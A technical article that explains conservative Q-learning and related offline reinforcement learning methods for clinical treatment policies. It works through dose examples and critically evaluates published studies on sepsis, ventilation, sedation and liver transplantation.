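If every combination of state and treatment has its own Q-value, the solution takes two lines. The part of the objective that involves one treatment in one state is α(μ – β)Q + ½β(Q – y)², and setting its derivative to zero gives

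$$\alpha(\mu-\beta)+\beta(Q-y)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu}{\beta}-1\right)$$

A treatment therefore loses value if clinicians gave it less often than μ does, and gains value if they gave it more often. If they never gave it, no squared error counteracts the decrease, so its value falls without limit. The theorems avoid this case by assuming that β is above zero.

The earlier table of three doses shows the effect. Let μ be uniform, so that each dose has a probability of one third:

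| Dose | Share of records | Ordinary estimate | CQL, α = 0.01 | CQL, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 0.70 | 0.704 | 0.744 |
| Medium | 39.6% | 0.72 | 0.722 | 0.736 |
| High | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.177 | –7.233 |

With the weaker penalty, the policy avoids the high dose and chooses the medium dose, which is the best option, but the stronger penalty makes it choose the low dose only because clinicians gave it more often. The policy chooses the medium dose for any α between about 0.003 and 0.07. Finding that range requires knowing that the high dose is dangerous, which the data don't show because all four patients who received it survived.

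The same penalty would also make a rare treatment that saves lives look worse than it is, because the penalty depends on the share of patients who received the treatment, not on their number. If the hospital had a million records of this state and all 4,000 patients on the high dose had survived, the evidence for that dose would be very strong, but its estimated value at α = 0.01 would still be 0.177. At that setting, a treatment given to fewer than about 1.2% of these patients could not beat the medium dose, even if everyone who received it survived. More data would help only if the designer also reduced α.

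In practice, most programs let μ follow the current Q-values instead of fixing it. The version that Kumar and colleagues recommend makes μ proportional to exp(Q), which turns the first average into

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)\Big]$$

This penalizes whichever treatments currently score highest. In the example, the high dose then has a final score of 0.36 with α = 0.01. With α = 0.1, the low dose again scores higher than the medium dose (0.723 against 0.705).

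The exponential also makes the result depend on the scale of the rewards. The high dose initially receives 40% of μ if the reward for survival is 1, but practically all of it if the reward is 100. Even with a fixed μ, α must grow in proportion to the rewards to have the same effect, so values of α from studies with different rewards are not comparable.

### What the theorems promise

The strongest theorem applies to a version of CQL without the upward push. Its solution is Q = y − αμ/β, so Q never exceeds y. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned Q-value is at or below the true one for every treatment in every recorded state if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. The proof requires μ to include only treatments found in the records.

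The usual version includes the upward push, and its guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the treatments a policy chooses, and only if μ equals that policy, written π. For the last decision in a record, the estimated value of the policy is

$$\hat V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,y(s,a)-\alpha\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

The second sum measures how far the policy departs from the clinicians' pattern. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two are identical. The penalty for an earlier decision also includes the penalties at later steps, discounted by γ.

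This version can still overestimate the value of individual treatments. For example, the low dose in the table rises from 0.70 to 0.744. The table uses a uniform μ, so the theorem does not cover it.

If the observed survival rates in the example are correct for the low and medium doses and the true rate for the high dose is 50%, whether conservative Q-learning underestimates a policy's average value depends on the policy. At α = 0.01, a policy of always giving the high dose gets a value of 1 – 0.01 × 249 = –1.49, far below the true 0.50. The clinicians' own mixture of doses gets no penalty. Its estimated survival is 70.9% and its true survival is 70.7%, and no choice of α would remove that small overestimate. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires a larger α as the policy approaches the clinicians' own.

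A further theorem shows that CQL selects the policy that maximises the value estimated from the records minus α times the policy's departure from the behaviour policy. At α = 0.01, that policy would give the low dose to 33% of patients, the medium dose to 61% and the high dose to 6%, more than fifteen times the clinicians' share. Its estimated survival is 72.0%, but only 70.0% of patients would survive, fewer than under the clinicians. At α = 0.1, the high dose falls to 1% of patients and survival is 70.6%, so the policy does almost no harm but is no improvement. With a small α, CQL can therefore select a policy that is worse than current care.

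Kumar and colleagues address this risk with a safe-improvement theorem, under which the new policy is, with high probability, worse than the behaviour policy by at most a margin ζ. The margin shrinks as records accumulate, but one part of it contains the factor γR/(1 – γ)², where *R* is the largest possible reward. At the usual γ of 0.99, this factor is 9,900 × R. With 25 treatments and about 270 decisions per state, as in the AI Clinician's data, that part of ζ is at least about 6,000 × R, multiplied by a constant for the noise in the transitions. Two sepsis policies can differ in value by at most 2R, because the only reward is the final one, so the theorem rules out no level of harm unless the constant is below about 1/3,000.

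The lower bound holds during training only if the policy changes slowly. Kumar and colleagues extend their results to linear models and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. In all these theorems, the "true" value is the one that unlimited records of the same kind would give, so a hidden confounder can make a treatment look better than it is without violating any bound.

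### Do the bounds hold in experiments?

Researchers can test this claim on a simulated robot by running the policy and measuring its real return, as Kumar and colleagues did with three datasets for a hopping robot. The standard version of CQL underestimated its policies' returns by 43, 11 and 7 points, while the version that lowers every value underestimated them by 151, 23 and 157. The standard version's estimates were therefore much less pessimistic, although its guarantee is weaker. The method from *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, which keeps a policy within the support, overestimated returns by between 4 and 1,399 points. Taking the lowest estimate from several networks, another common precaution, overestimated them by at least 2,400 points and sometimes by trillions.

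CQL also produced better policies, mainly when the data mixed good and bad behaviour. On recordings of a walking robot that combined expert and random actions, it scored 91, while no other method scored above 3. On recordings from an expert alone, simple imitation did about as well for two of three robots. The result on mixed data is encouraging for medicine, because hospital records also combine decisions of varying quality. But random actions provide data on what happens after a bad choice, and hospital records contain much less of it because clinicians try hard to avoid bad choices.

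### What happened with clinical data

Medical researchers soon adopted CQL. Kondrup and colleagues used it to choose ventilator settings in intensive care. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) used it to decide, second by second, whether to ventilate patients waking from general anaesthesia. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2024) used it to set the dose of a sedative every six hours. These early studies remain useful for judging newer ones, such as *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which applied CQL to daily doses of steroids.

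All three compared CQL with the clinicians' policy by fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which fits a separate Q-function to the policy under test. They also tested the policy on data from other hospitals:

| Decision | Data | CQL policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation on waking | 14,306 operations, Seoul | above 0.185 | below –0.406 |
| | 406 operations, second Korean hospital | above 0.506 | below 0.154 |
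| Dexmedetomidine | 2,531 intensive-care stays, Seoul | 0.390 | –0.051 |
| | 274 stays, Salzburg | 0.186 | –0.436 |
| Glucocorticoids in sepsis | 3,070 patients, MIMIC-IV | 1.94 | 1.84 |
| | 372 patients, eICU database | 1.82 | 1.71 |

The ventilation figures are limits of 95% confidence intervals, and the others are averages. CQL has the best score in every row, but there are good reasons to doubt these scores.

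The ventilation study trained 300 models on different random parts of the data and reported the best one, which tends to favour models that scored well by chance. Patients were less stable the further clinicians departed from the model's advice. That could mean the advice was good, or that unstable patients forced clinicians to act differently.

In the dexmedetomidine study, a second evaluation method, weighted importance sampling, reversed the result. It gave the CQL policy –0.475 and the clinicians 0.283 on the Seoul data. The CQL estimate is almost useless, because its effective sample size was 3.33 out of 2,531 stays and its confidence interval ran from –3.2 to 1.2. The clinicians' figure is much more reliable, because every importance weight is 1 when the method evaluates the clinicians' own policy, so it returns the average observed outcome. FQE estimated –0.051 for the same policy,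 so it was wrong by about a third of a point on the one policy whose value researchers can observe directly. Most of CQL's apparent advantage disappears when its FQE estimate is compared with 0.283 instead.

The steroid scores have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues describe a reward of +1 for survival and –1 for death, with optional bonuses of at most 0.15 a day for improvements in organ function and blood sugar. Since 38.6% of the MIMIC-IV patients died, the survival and death rewards average about 0.23. Even if every patient earned the full bonus on all seven days, the clinicians' average would be about 1.3, yet the reported value is 1.84. The reported scores are inconsistent with the stated reward, so a difference of 0.10 between the two policies means little.

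The steroid policy recommended treatment less often than clinicians gave it. On the first day in intensive care, it would have treated 55% of MIMIC-IV patients, compared with the 63% clinicians treated, and 22% of eICU patients, compared with 47%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy may avoid unnecessary exposure to steroids. The penalty could also explain the difference. Clinicians spread their treated patients over nine dose levels, while all untreated patients fall into one, so "no steroid" may have been the most common single choice and gained value for that reason alone.

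In *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning*, Melehy, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained CQL on the records of 43,595 people on the US liver transplant waiting list. The possible actions at each step were to transplant the available organ, wait, or remove the patient from the list. They tried six values of α from 0 to 1 and chose 0.1.

On held-out patients, the policy would have avoided 73% of the donor-recipient pairings that ended in graft failure or death. It would have given a transplant to 93% of patients whose real transplant succeeded, and to 47% of those who died on the waiting list or became too ill for a transplant. The corresponding figures for a simple rule of transplanting whenever a standard severity score (MELD) reaches 30 were 62%, 49% and 41%, and that rule required more transplants.

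CQL clearly balanced these goals better than the rule did. But the 93% includes patients whom the policy matched with a different donor, and nobody knows how those operations would have gone. The policy also assigned about 6,900 transplants in a group where 5,334 patients had actually received one, because it could assign the same liver to several patients. When Melehy and colleagues removed each organ after use, 85% of the patients lost from the list received a transplant, but the supply of donors was still far larger than in reality. They say the system is not ready for operational use.

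### When clinicians nearly always choose the same treatment

Doctors may choose a poor treatment in most cases because they lack time or experience, or because patients prefer it. CQL then raises the estimated value of that treatment and lowers the estimates for better but less common ones. Nambiar and colleagues, whose diabetes rules served as an action filter, propose changing the mix of records before training.

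Their method counts the records of each treatment and computes the average count. Undersampling draws fewer records of treatments above a chosen multiple of that average. Oversampling draws records of the rarer treatments repeatedly. Within a treatment, the draws are random, so they do not systematically change how patients fared after it. If resampling multiplies a treatment's share by *w*, its CQL value becomes

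$$Q=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu}{w\beta}-1\right)$$

For a rare treatment, *w* is above 1 and the penalty shrinks. The three doses show how much depends on the kind of resampling. Here α is 0.1 and the target is the average of 333 records per dose:

| Dose | Original records | Undersampling only | Under- and oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.744 | 0.733 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.72 |
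| High | –7.233 | –4.489 | 1.00 |

Undersampling works well here. It treats the two common doses equally, so the medium dose ranks first because of its higher survival rate, while the high dose remains heavily penalized. Complete rebalancing brings back the original mistake. It copies the records of the four high-dose patients, who survived by luck, until they count as 333 patients, which removes the penalty without adding any information about the high dose.

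Nambiar and colleagues report that CQL with sampling improved expected outcomes over ordinary CQL for both diabetes and sepsis, while staying close to clinical practice. They use a single number to tune the degree of resampling, rather than always rebalancing the data completely. This number matters as much for safety as α does, because both determine how much evidence a treatment needs before the policy may recommend it. Oversampling a rare treatment is easier to justify when the data still contain thousands of records of it.

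### Familiar treatments that lead to unfamiliar patients

A policy can choose a well-supported treatment at every step and still bring a patient into a state that is rare in the records. Suppose clinicians sharply reduce a vasopressor in 10% of decisions. If there are five dose levels and μ is uniform, CQL lowers the value of that choice by only α. But a policy that made the choice six times in a row would follow a course that only one patient in a million had followed, assuming the clinicians' choices were independent.

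This problem does not arise during training, because each Bellman backup uses a next state that occurred in the records. It appears when the policy starts to treat patients. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, therefore restrict the states a policy may reach as well as its treatments. Their method has four steps:

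1. A classifier, which they call a guardian, learns a boundary around the combinations of state and treatment in the records.
2. A second model learns from the same records how patients respond to treatment, so that the program can simulate a whole course of care.
3. Each simulated step outside the boundary adds a cost of 1.
4. The program searches for the policy with the highest reward whose expected total cost stays below a limit.

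With g = 1 outside the boundary and 0 inside, the limit *c* applies to the discounted sum over all steps *h*:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h \gamma^h g(s_h,a_h)\right]\le c$$

Even if each treatment in a series is common, the series can violate this constraint by leading to an unfamiliar patient state. A harmful treatment that clinicians often give satisfies the constraint, so separate limits cover medical dangers such as low blood pressure.

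Yan and colleagues also give a formula for the number of records that keeps the policy inside the familiar region with a chosen probability. Let δ be the accepted chance that the boundary is wrong, and Δ the difference between the two coverage levels used to draw it. The formula requires

$$N>\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\Delta}}$$

With δ at 5% and Δ at 0.01, 13 records would be enough, however many variables describe the patient. That is very hard to believe, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such estimates, would require about 15,000 records even for a boundary fixed in advance. The guarantee also depends on the simulated patients behaving like real ones.

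On MIMIC-III sepsis data, Yan and colleagues estimate that their policy would reduce mortality by 78% and raise the reward by 51% compared with clinicians. If 20% of patients die now, mortality would fall to 4.4%. An error in the estimate is more likely than an improvement that large from better use of existing treatments.

They also overstate CQL's limits when they claim that it can only imitate clinicians, not improve on them. In the dose example with α = 0.01 and a uniform μ, CQL gives every patient the medium dose, which clinicians gave to only 40% of patients. CQL also easily outperformed imitation on the mixed robot recordings.

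*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in patients whose failing hearts depend on a small pump. Clinicians must decide how quickly to reduce the pump's support, and practice varies widely between teams. The method learns a model of how patients respond and uses data density to discourage the policy from entering situations that the records cover sparsely. It also adjusts the reward to reflect clinical goals.

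Tumay and colleagues evaluated the policy with a "digital twin", a neural network that simulates the patient's circulation. On real and synthetic data, the policy achieved a 28% higher reward than other offline methods and scored 82.6% higher on clinical measures. The digital twin allows them to examine whole courses of treatment that no patient followed, but the results depend on the accuracy of the simulation, which is least reliable where records are scarce.

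Like CQL, both methods have difficulty with rare treatments that work, because a better course of care may pass through states that few patients have reached. They also cannot always avoid states that the records do not cover. A patient may arrive at the hospital in such a state, or deteriorate into one under any treatment, and the policy still has to recommend something.

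## Do the three techniques work when combined?

Combining the three techniques seems sensible because each addresses a different problem. Ren and Liao combined them in a model called HCT-RL (Historical Causal Transformer) and concluded that the combination suppresses the palliative confounder. In their tests, HCT-RL followed guidelines more closely than MedDT, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell which technique, if any, was responsible. The propensity weights can also undo much of the protection that conservative Q-learning provides.

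### The failure that HCT-RL should prevent

HCT-RL should prevent toxic mimicry, in which a policy reduces support for patients with rising lactate because clinicians did so in comfort care. The usual measures can miss this problem, because a policy that perfectly copied every withdrawal of support would have no imitation error.

Ren and Liao add that end-of-life decisions differ between racial, ethnic and socioeconomic groups. If comfort care is more common in some groups, toxic mimicry could lead to undertreatment of patients who already face disparities in intensive care, though Ren and Liao did not test for this.

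### How HCT-RL learns

Training has four linked steps, all based on *z*, the encoder's summary of the patient's recent states:

1. A propensity network estimates how likely clinicians were to give each dose, using a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on *z*.
2. The program turns each propensity into a clipped inverse weight, *w*.
3. A network called the critic learns Q-values from a weighted squared error and a conservative penalty.
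4. A network called the actor learns to propose doses, partly by raising the Q-value and partly by imitating clinicians.

The critic minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,(Q(z,a)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_{\tilde a}\exp Q(z,\tilde a)-Q(z,a)\Big]$$

The target *y* is the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the dose the actor would give next. The doses ã in the penalty come partly from random draws between 0 and 5 and partly from the actor, and α is 1.0. The actor minimizes

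$$-\mathbb{E}\big[Q(z,\hat a)\big]+2.5\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1+20\cdot\mathbf{1}[a>0.01])\,\lVert\hat a-a\rVert^2\big]+10\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat s'-s'\rVert^2\big]$$

Here â is the proposed dose and *a* is the clinicians' dose. The middle term is the imitation loss, in which a recorded dose above 0.01 counts 21 times as much as a dose of zero. The last term trains the model to predict the patient's next state, s′. Ren and Liao expect this to steer the encoder towards physiology and away from copying treatments. It could also do the reverse, because the encoder doesn't receive the clinicians' dose. The patient's next blood pressure depends on that dose, so inferring it would improve the prediction.

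The shield may also hide less than intended if the state variables contain information about treatment. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) used the same data preparation and the same number of state variables (44), including the total fluid given so far. In *sepsis cohort*, a Python version of the AI Clinician's preparation code, that total already includes fluid from the current four hours. Subtracting the previous total gives the exact fluid dose that the model is supposed to choose.

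The same code uses the current vasopressor dose to calculate the SOFA score. A patient with a mean arterial pressure of 75 mmHg who is not on the drug gets no points for circulation, but gets four on any dose above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. HCT-RL's high imitation error suggests that it either lacked these variables or made little use of them.

### Scores on the usual measures

MedDT imitated clinicians much more closely than HCT-RL did, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 on held-out patients, against 0.0742. Past doses probably explain part of this gap, since *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025) also found that treatment information improved model performance, especially for Transformers, which both systems are built on.

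MedDT may have had another advantage. Its input includes the return-to-go, which in the records can reveal whether the patient survived. Ren and Liao do not say which value they supplied during testing. If they used the recorded one, the input contained information about the patient's outcome that no clinician could have had when choosing a treatment.

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) also favoured MedDT, by 65.29 ± 1.10 to 63.43 ± 0.84. FQE estimates future reward, though Ren and Liao treat the higher score as a sign of better imitation. Taken at face value, the scores mean patients would do slightly better under MedDT, but the ranges overlap and the estimates come from the same confounded records.

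The paper doesn't define the reward, so these scores are hard to interpret further. Values in the sixties would fit the AI Clinician's reward of ±100. *Reward Design* used ±15 for survival and death, with smaller rewards and penalties for changes in lactate and the SOFA score. If HCT-RL's reward also included lactate, the critic would have trained on the same marker that one of the audits later varies.

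For both models, Ren and Liao kept the version with the lowest imitation error on validation data. They used the same criterion to choose which of five training runs to report in most of their results, although they consider this measure unable to detect dangerous behaviour. Selecting on imitation error may also have favoured versions of HCT-RL in which the Q-values had little influence.

### Noise in an unimportant measurement

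Ren and Liao then put both models through three tests, which they call counterfactual clinical audits. Each test alters part of a patient's recorded state and measures how the recommended doses change.

The first adds random noise to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, at all six steps. They regard creatinine as non-critical for these treatments, so a sound policy should barely react. The sensitivity score is the average size of the change in the two doses. The figures in their text come from one training run, and their summary table averages five:

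| Data | Training runs | MedDT | HCT-RL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One | 0.058 | 0.021 | 2.8 |
| MIMIC-III | Five | 0.060 ± 0.006 | 0.032 ± 0.008 | 1.9 |
| MIMIC-IV | One | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| MIMIC-IV | Five | 0.062 ± 0.028 | 0.003 ± 0.003 | 21 |

HCT-RL is less sensitive in every comparison. According to the text, MedDT became more sensitive on the newer database, but its five-run average hardly changed, from 0.060 to 0.062. The gap widened because HCT-RL's average sensitivity fell to a tenth of its earlier value. A model can score well on this measure by responding weakly to everything, and would score perfectly if it gave every patient the same dose.

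The results also don't fit the proposed cause. Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's sensitivity to its use of past doses, but adding noise to creatinine leaves those doses unchanged, so a model that only repeated the last dose would have a sensitivity of zero.

Creatinine may be relevant because it contributes to the SOFA score. A clinician may also give less fluid to a patient whose kidneys are failing, so some reaction to creatinine could be appropriate.

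### Rising lactate

The second audit targets the palliative confounder by replacing a patient's lactate at all six steps with one fixed level and leaving everything else as recorded. The level rises in 15 equal increments from two standard deviations below the average to five above. Ren and Liao average the recommended treatment over all test patients at each level, then compute Spearman's rank correlation between lactate and average treatment. The correlation is +1 if average treatment rises with every increase in lactate and –1 if it falls with every increase.

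HCT-RL's treatment rose by about 10% over the whole lactate range (correlation +1.00). MedDT's fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate and then partly recovered (correlation −0.67). This contrast is the main evidence that MedDT learned toxic mimicry and HCT-RL did not.

The correlations overstate the strength of the evidence because they come from a single training run of each model, and Ren and Liao acknowledge that the variation between runs needs more study. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the change, so a steady rise totalling only 0.1% would also give +1.00.

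The audit also combines the two drug doses into one score, the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a policy recommends 1.0 units of fluid and 0.5 of vasopressor at low lactate, and 1.2 and 0.25 at high lactate. The score rises by about 10%, although the vasopressor dose has halved. Likewise, MedDT's 15% fall could come entirely from fluids. With the same starting doses, a 19% cut in fluid alone would produce it.

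Such a cut isn't necessarily a sign of comfort care. The audit holds lactate high for 24 hours, and a patient in that condition has often had a lot of fluid already, so clinicians may have good reason to give less. Some of the altered states are also implausible. If lactate's standard deviation is more than half its average, the lowest level in the sweep is negative, and the percentage changes would be measured from an impossible baseline.

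As with creatinine, MedDT's past doses stay the same while lactate changes, so copying the last dose would produce a flat line. The fall must come from a relationship between lactate and dose that MedDT learned, and a shielded model could learn one too.

### Falling blood pressure

The third audit lowers mean arterial pressure in ten steps, from one standard deviation above the average to two below. In one version only the pressure changes, while in the other, heart rate and lactate rise at the same time, from half a standard deviation below the average to two above, as they might when several organs are failing. A good policy should raise the vasopressor dose more steeply in the second version.

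HCT-RL did so on both databases. MedDT's response was almost the same in both versions on MIMIC-III, and on MIMIC-IV it recommended less vasopressor when the other signs of shock were present. The score is the difference between the two slopes:

$$\Delta=|\beta_{\text{several signs}}|-|\beta_{\text{pressure only}}|$$

The formula ignores the direction of each slope. A policy that raised the dose gently for low pressure alone (slope 0.1) and cut it sharply when other organs were failing (slope 0.3) would score +0.2 and pass. HCT-RL did not pass this way, because Ren and Liao's dose plots show that it gave a higher dose in the version with several signs.

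This audit measures vasopressors alone, so it helps interpret the lactate sweep. It makes it less likely that a rise in fluids was hiding a fall in HCT-RL's vasopressor dose. It also casts doubt on whether MedDT cut vasopressors as lactate rose. If it did, its dose on MIMIC-III should have been lower in the high-lactate version, unless the faster heart rate offset the effect. The two responses were nearly identical, so the fall in MedDT's dose during the sweep may have been mostly in fluids. That would not match the withdrawal of vasopressors that toxic mimicry is supposed to copy.

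### A second database from the same hospital

Ren and Liao present the MIMIC-IV results as external validation because they did not retrain the models. But both databases come from one Boston hospital, and PhysioNet, which distributes them, warns that they contain the same admissions from 2008 to 2012. Ren and Liao don't mention removing these patients, so some of the test patients may also have been in the training data.

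The paper does not repeat the lactate audit on MIMIC-IV, although it is the only audit designed to detect the palliative confounder. The paper still concludes that toxic mimicry is not specific to one dataset and gets worse on new data. The closest evidence for this is MedDT's lower vasopressor dose under multi-organ stress on MIMIC-IV, which is worrying but could have other causes.

### What else could make the doses rise?

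HCT-RL and MedDT differ in at least five ways that could affect the audits:

| | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Past doses in the input | Yes | No |
| Return-to-go in the input | Yes | No |
| Imitation loss | All doses count equally | Doses above 0.01 count 21 times |
| Q-values | None | With propensity weights and a conservative penalty |
| Prediction of the next state | No | Yes |

The imitation loss could explain the lactate result without any of the three safety techniques. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 patients with very high lactate received no vasopressor and the others received 0.40, so a shielded model with an ordinary squared error predicted 0.28 for all of them. If all patients with moderately high lactate receive 0.30, that model's dose falls from 0.30 to 0.28 as lactate rises.

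Now let each active dose count 21 times. The prediction at very high lactate becomes

$$\frac{70\times21\times0.40}{70\times21+30}=0.392$$

The dose now rises with lactate, because the 30 patients in comfort care make up only 2% of the total weight. This assumes that the 0.01 threshold applies to each drug separately, which the paper leaves unclear.

The same weight leads to overtreatment elsewhere. If 20 of 100 patients receive 0.20 and the rest need no drug, the weighted prediction is 0.168 for everyone, more than four times the average recorded dose. This may partly explain HCT-RL's high imitation error. None of the three audits would detect the overtreatment, because they measure changes in dose, not whether doses are too high to begin with.

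Learning from outcomes could also raise the doses, even without any safety technique. If all 30 patients in comfort care die and half of the other 70 survive, Q-learning assigns a value of 0 to giving no vasopressor and 0.5 to giving the higher dose. At least part of that difference comes from the decision to stop treatment, but Q-learning attributes it to the drug. The policy would move toward what guidelines recommend for the wrong reason, and it could overestimate how much the drug helps.

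Conservative Q-learning is a less likely explanation. Ren and Liao write that it stops the critic from overestimating the value of reducing doses, but this holds only where such reductions are rare. Where clinicians often withdrew the drug, the penalty raises the value of withdrawal. In *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*, Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022) found that it produced a policy closer to the physicians' than ordinary deep Q-learning did, and a policy drawn towards recorded practice can also be drawn towards the withdrawals in those records.

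Researchers normally separate these explanations with an ablation study, in which they remove one component at a time and retrain the model, but Ren and Liao do not report one. The easiest informative test would be to train MedDT with the same 21-fold weight on active doses. If its doses then rose with lactate, the case for the three techniques would lose most of its support.

### Were the palliative patients in the data?

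Ren and Liao write that very high lactate often coincides with a move to palliative care in their training data, but they give no count. They also say they followed the data preparation used for the AI Clinician, whose developers tried to exclude such patients.

The code in *sepsis cohort* applies two rules:

- It removes patients who died within 90 days if their vasopressor dose had exceeded 0.3 but was zero at the last step, their last SOFA score was at least half its peak, and their record had fewer than 20 steps.
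- It removes patients who died within 48 hours of leaving intensive care, or while still there, if death or discharge came less than 24 hours after the record ended.

The second rule applies regardless of the patient's vasopressor dose. People in septic shock seldom live long without vasopressors, so the two rules together probably remove most patients whose clinicians stopped the drug during the recorded period. If Ren and Liao applied both rules, MedDT would have few examples of the pattern they describe to learn from.

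Such patients may have been uncommon even before these exclusions. In *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, which covers 136,236 US admissions, 0.6% of patients were receiving only comfort measures within the first 24 hours, and clinicians had partly withdrawn treatment from another 0.5%. Those figures include all diagnoses and leave out later decisions. The share could be far larger among patients with very high lactate, who are much more likely to die.

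The exclusions also miss some patients whose care changed later. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020), a replication of the AI Clinician, describes a man with advanced lung cancer whose team gradually reduced his vasopressors as his condition improved. Twelve days after his record ended, he, his family and the team chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. The data therefore link a reduction made because he was improving to a death within 90 days. A case like this makes reducing the drug look dangerous, so it would push a policy that learns from outcomes towards overtreatment, the opposite of toxic mimicry.

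The database has a label for comfort care, contrary to Ren and Liao's argument that the records contain no label to distinguish it from other reasons for lowering a dose. The usual sepsis variables do not include this label. reprodICU's *CODE STATUS*, a guide to extracting code status from intensive-care databases, lists "Comfort measures only" among the entries that staff could chart in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* used code status from MIMIC-IV to follow patients who began with full treatment, and found that 146 of them (25.8%) later had an order against resuscitation or intubation.

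Some patients have no such entries, and that study had to exclude them. Staff may also chart a decision hours after making it. The entries would still allow a direct test of toxic mimicry. Researchers could count the patients with very high lactate who were in comfort care, remove their records from the start of comfort care, and retrain MedDT. If its dose still fell as lactate rose, the palliative confounder would probably not be the main cause.

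### Propensity weights weaken the conservative penalty

Two of the techniques also work against each other in the critic. Propensity weights make each record of a rare treatment count for more, while the conservative penalty lowers the value of a treatment because it is rare. Ren and Liao do not discuss this conflict, but it follows from their objective.

Suppose again that every combination of state and treatment has its own Q-value, and that μ is fixed. Without weights, CQL lowers the value of a treatment by α(μ – β)/β. If *w* multiplies the squared error but not the penalty, the part of the objective that involves one treatment is

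$$\alpha(\mu-\beta)\,Q+\tfrac12\,\beta w\,(Q-y)^2$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha(\mu-\beta)+\beta w\,(Q-y)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q=y-\frac{\alpha(\mu-\beta)}{\beta w}$$

The penalty is severe for rare treatments because it is divided by β. A full inverse-propensity weight, w = 1/β, cancels this division and leaves a reduction in value of α(μ – β), which can never exceed α. A dose that 4 in 1,000 patients received then loses hardly more value than one that 100 in 1,000 received.

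The earlier example of three doses shows the consequences at α = 0.01. The weights here have an average of 1, as in HCT-RL, and the last column limits them to between 0.1 and 10 before dividing by the average:

| Dose | Share of records | Observed survival | CQL without weights | With full weights | With limited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 0.70 | 0.704 | 0.708 | 0.705 |
| Medium | 39.6% | 0.72 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.721 |
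| High | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.177 | 0.990 | 0.832 |

Without weights, the policy chooses the medium dose. With either kind of weight, it returns to the high dose, whose true survival rate is 50%, because the four lucky survivors now have enough weight to offset most of the penalty. Letting μ follow the Q-values, as HCT-RL does, changes little. The high dose ends at 0.82 with limited weights, compared with 0.36 without.

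A stronger penalty only partly helps. With limited weights, the range of α that leads to the medium dose shrinks from about 0.003–0.07 to about 0.017–0.048. With full weights, no value of α leads to the medium dose, because the policy chooses the high dose up to an α of about 0.17 and the low dose above that.

This calculation shows the direction of the effect, but HCT-RL may have behaved differently because a neural network shares its parameters between states, which can strengthen or weaken the conflict. HCT-RL's weights also depend on the unit of dose. If nearly all the weights hit the same limit, dividing them by their average makes them about 1, and the penalty works as usual.

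The reward is also not defined, which adds to the uncertainty. If it were +100 for survival and –100 for death, HCT-RL's α of 1.0 would correspond to about 0.0025 in the dose example, after adjusting for the factor of ½ missing from its squared error. With a uniform μ, the policy would choose the high dose at that α even without weights.

The penalty lowers the values of doses that no clinician gave as much as it would without weights, because those doses have no recorded outcomes to weight. The conflict arises for doses that a few patients received, where good outcomes that happened by chance can most easily mislead the model.

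A designer could avoid it by leaving the propensity weights out of the critic. In the simple case of separate Q-values, this would lose nothing because the weights only change the effect of the penalty.

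## Why does an unrecorded cause of treatment defeat all three?

Propensity weighting worked for the 1,000 patients in the earlier example because the records showed who was severely ill. Now delete that column. The same patients receive the same treatments and have the same outcomes, but only the first three columns of this table can be calculated from the records:

| Treatment | Patients | Survived | Survival if everyone had received it |
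|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 500 | 67% | 77.5% |
| Untreated | 500 | 80% | 65% |

The treatment still helps both mild and severe patients, yet it appears to lower survival by 13 percentage points. None of the three techniques corrects this:

- **Propensity weighting.** Clinicians treated half the patients, so the propensity is 0.5 for everyone and all the weights are equal. The estimates stay at 67% and 80%. A balance check would find nothing wrong, because no recorded variable differs between the groups.
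- **Conservative Q-learning.** Both options have plenty of support. With a uniform μ, the penalty is zero for both, whatever the value of α. If μ follows the Q-values, the penalty narrows the gap but can't reverse it, because it fades as the gap closes.
- **Causal action shielding.** With only one decision, there is no treatment history to hide. In a longer record, past treatments would be one of the few remaining clues to severity, and shielding would remove them.

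An action filter built on the same estimates would block the helpful treatment, as in the earlier example of confounding by indication.

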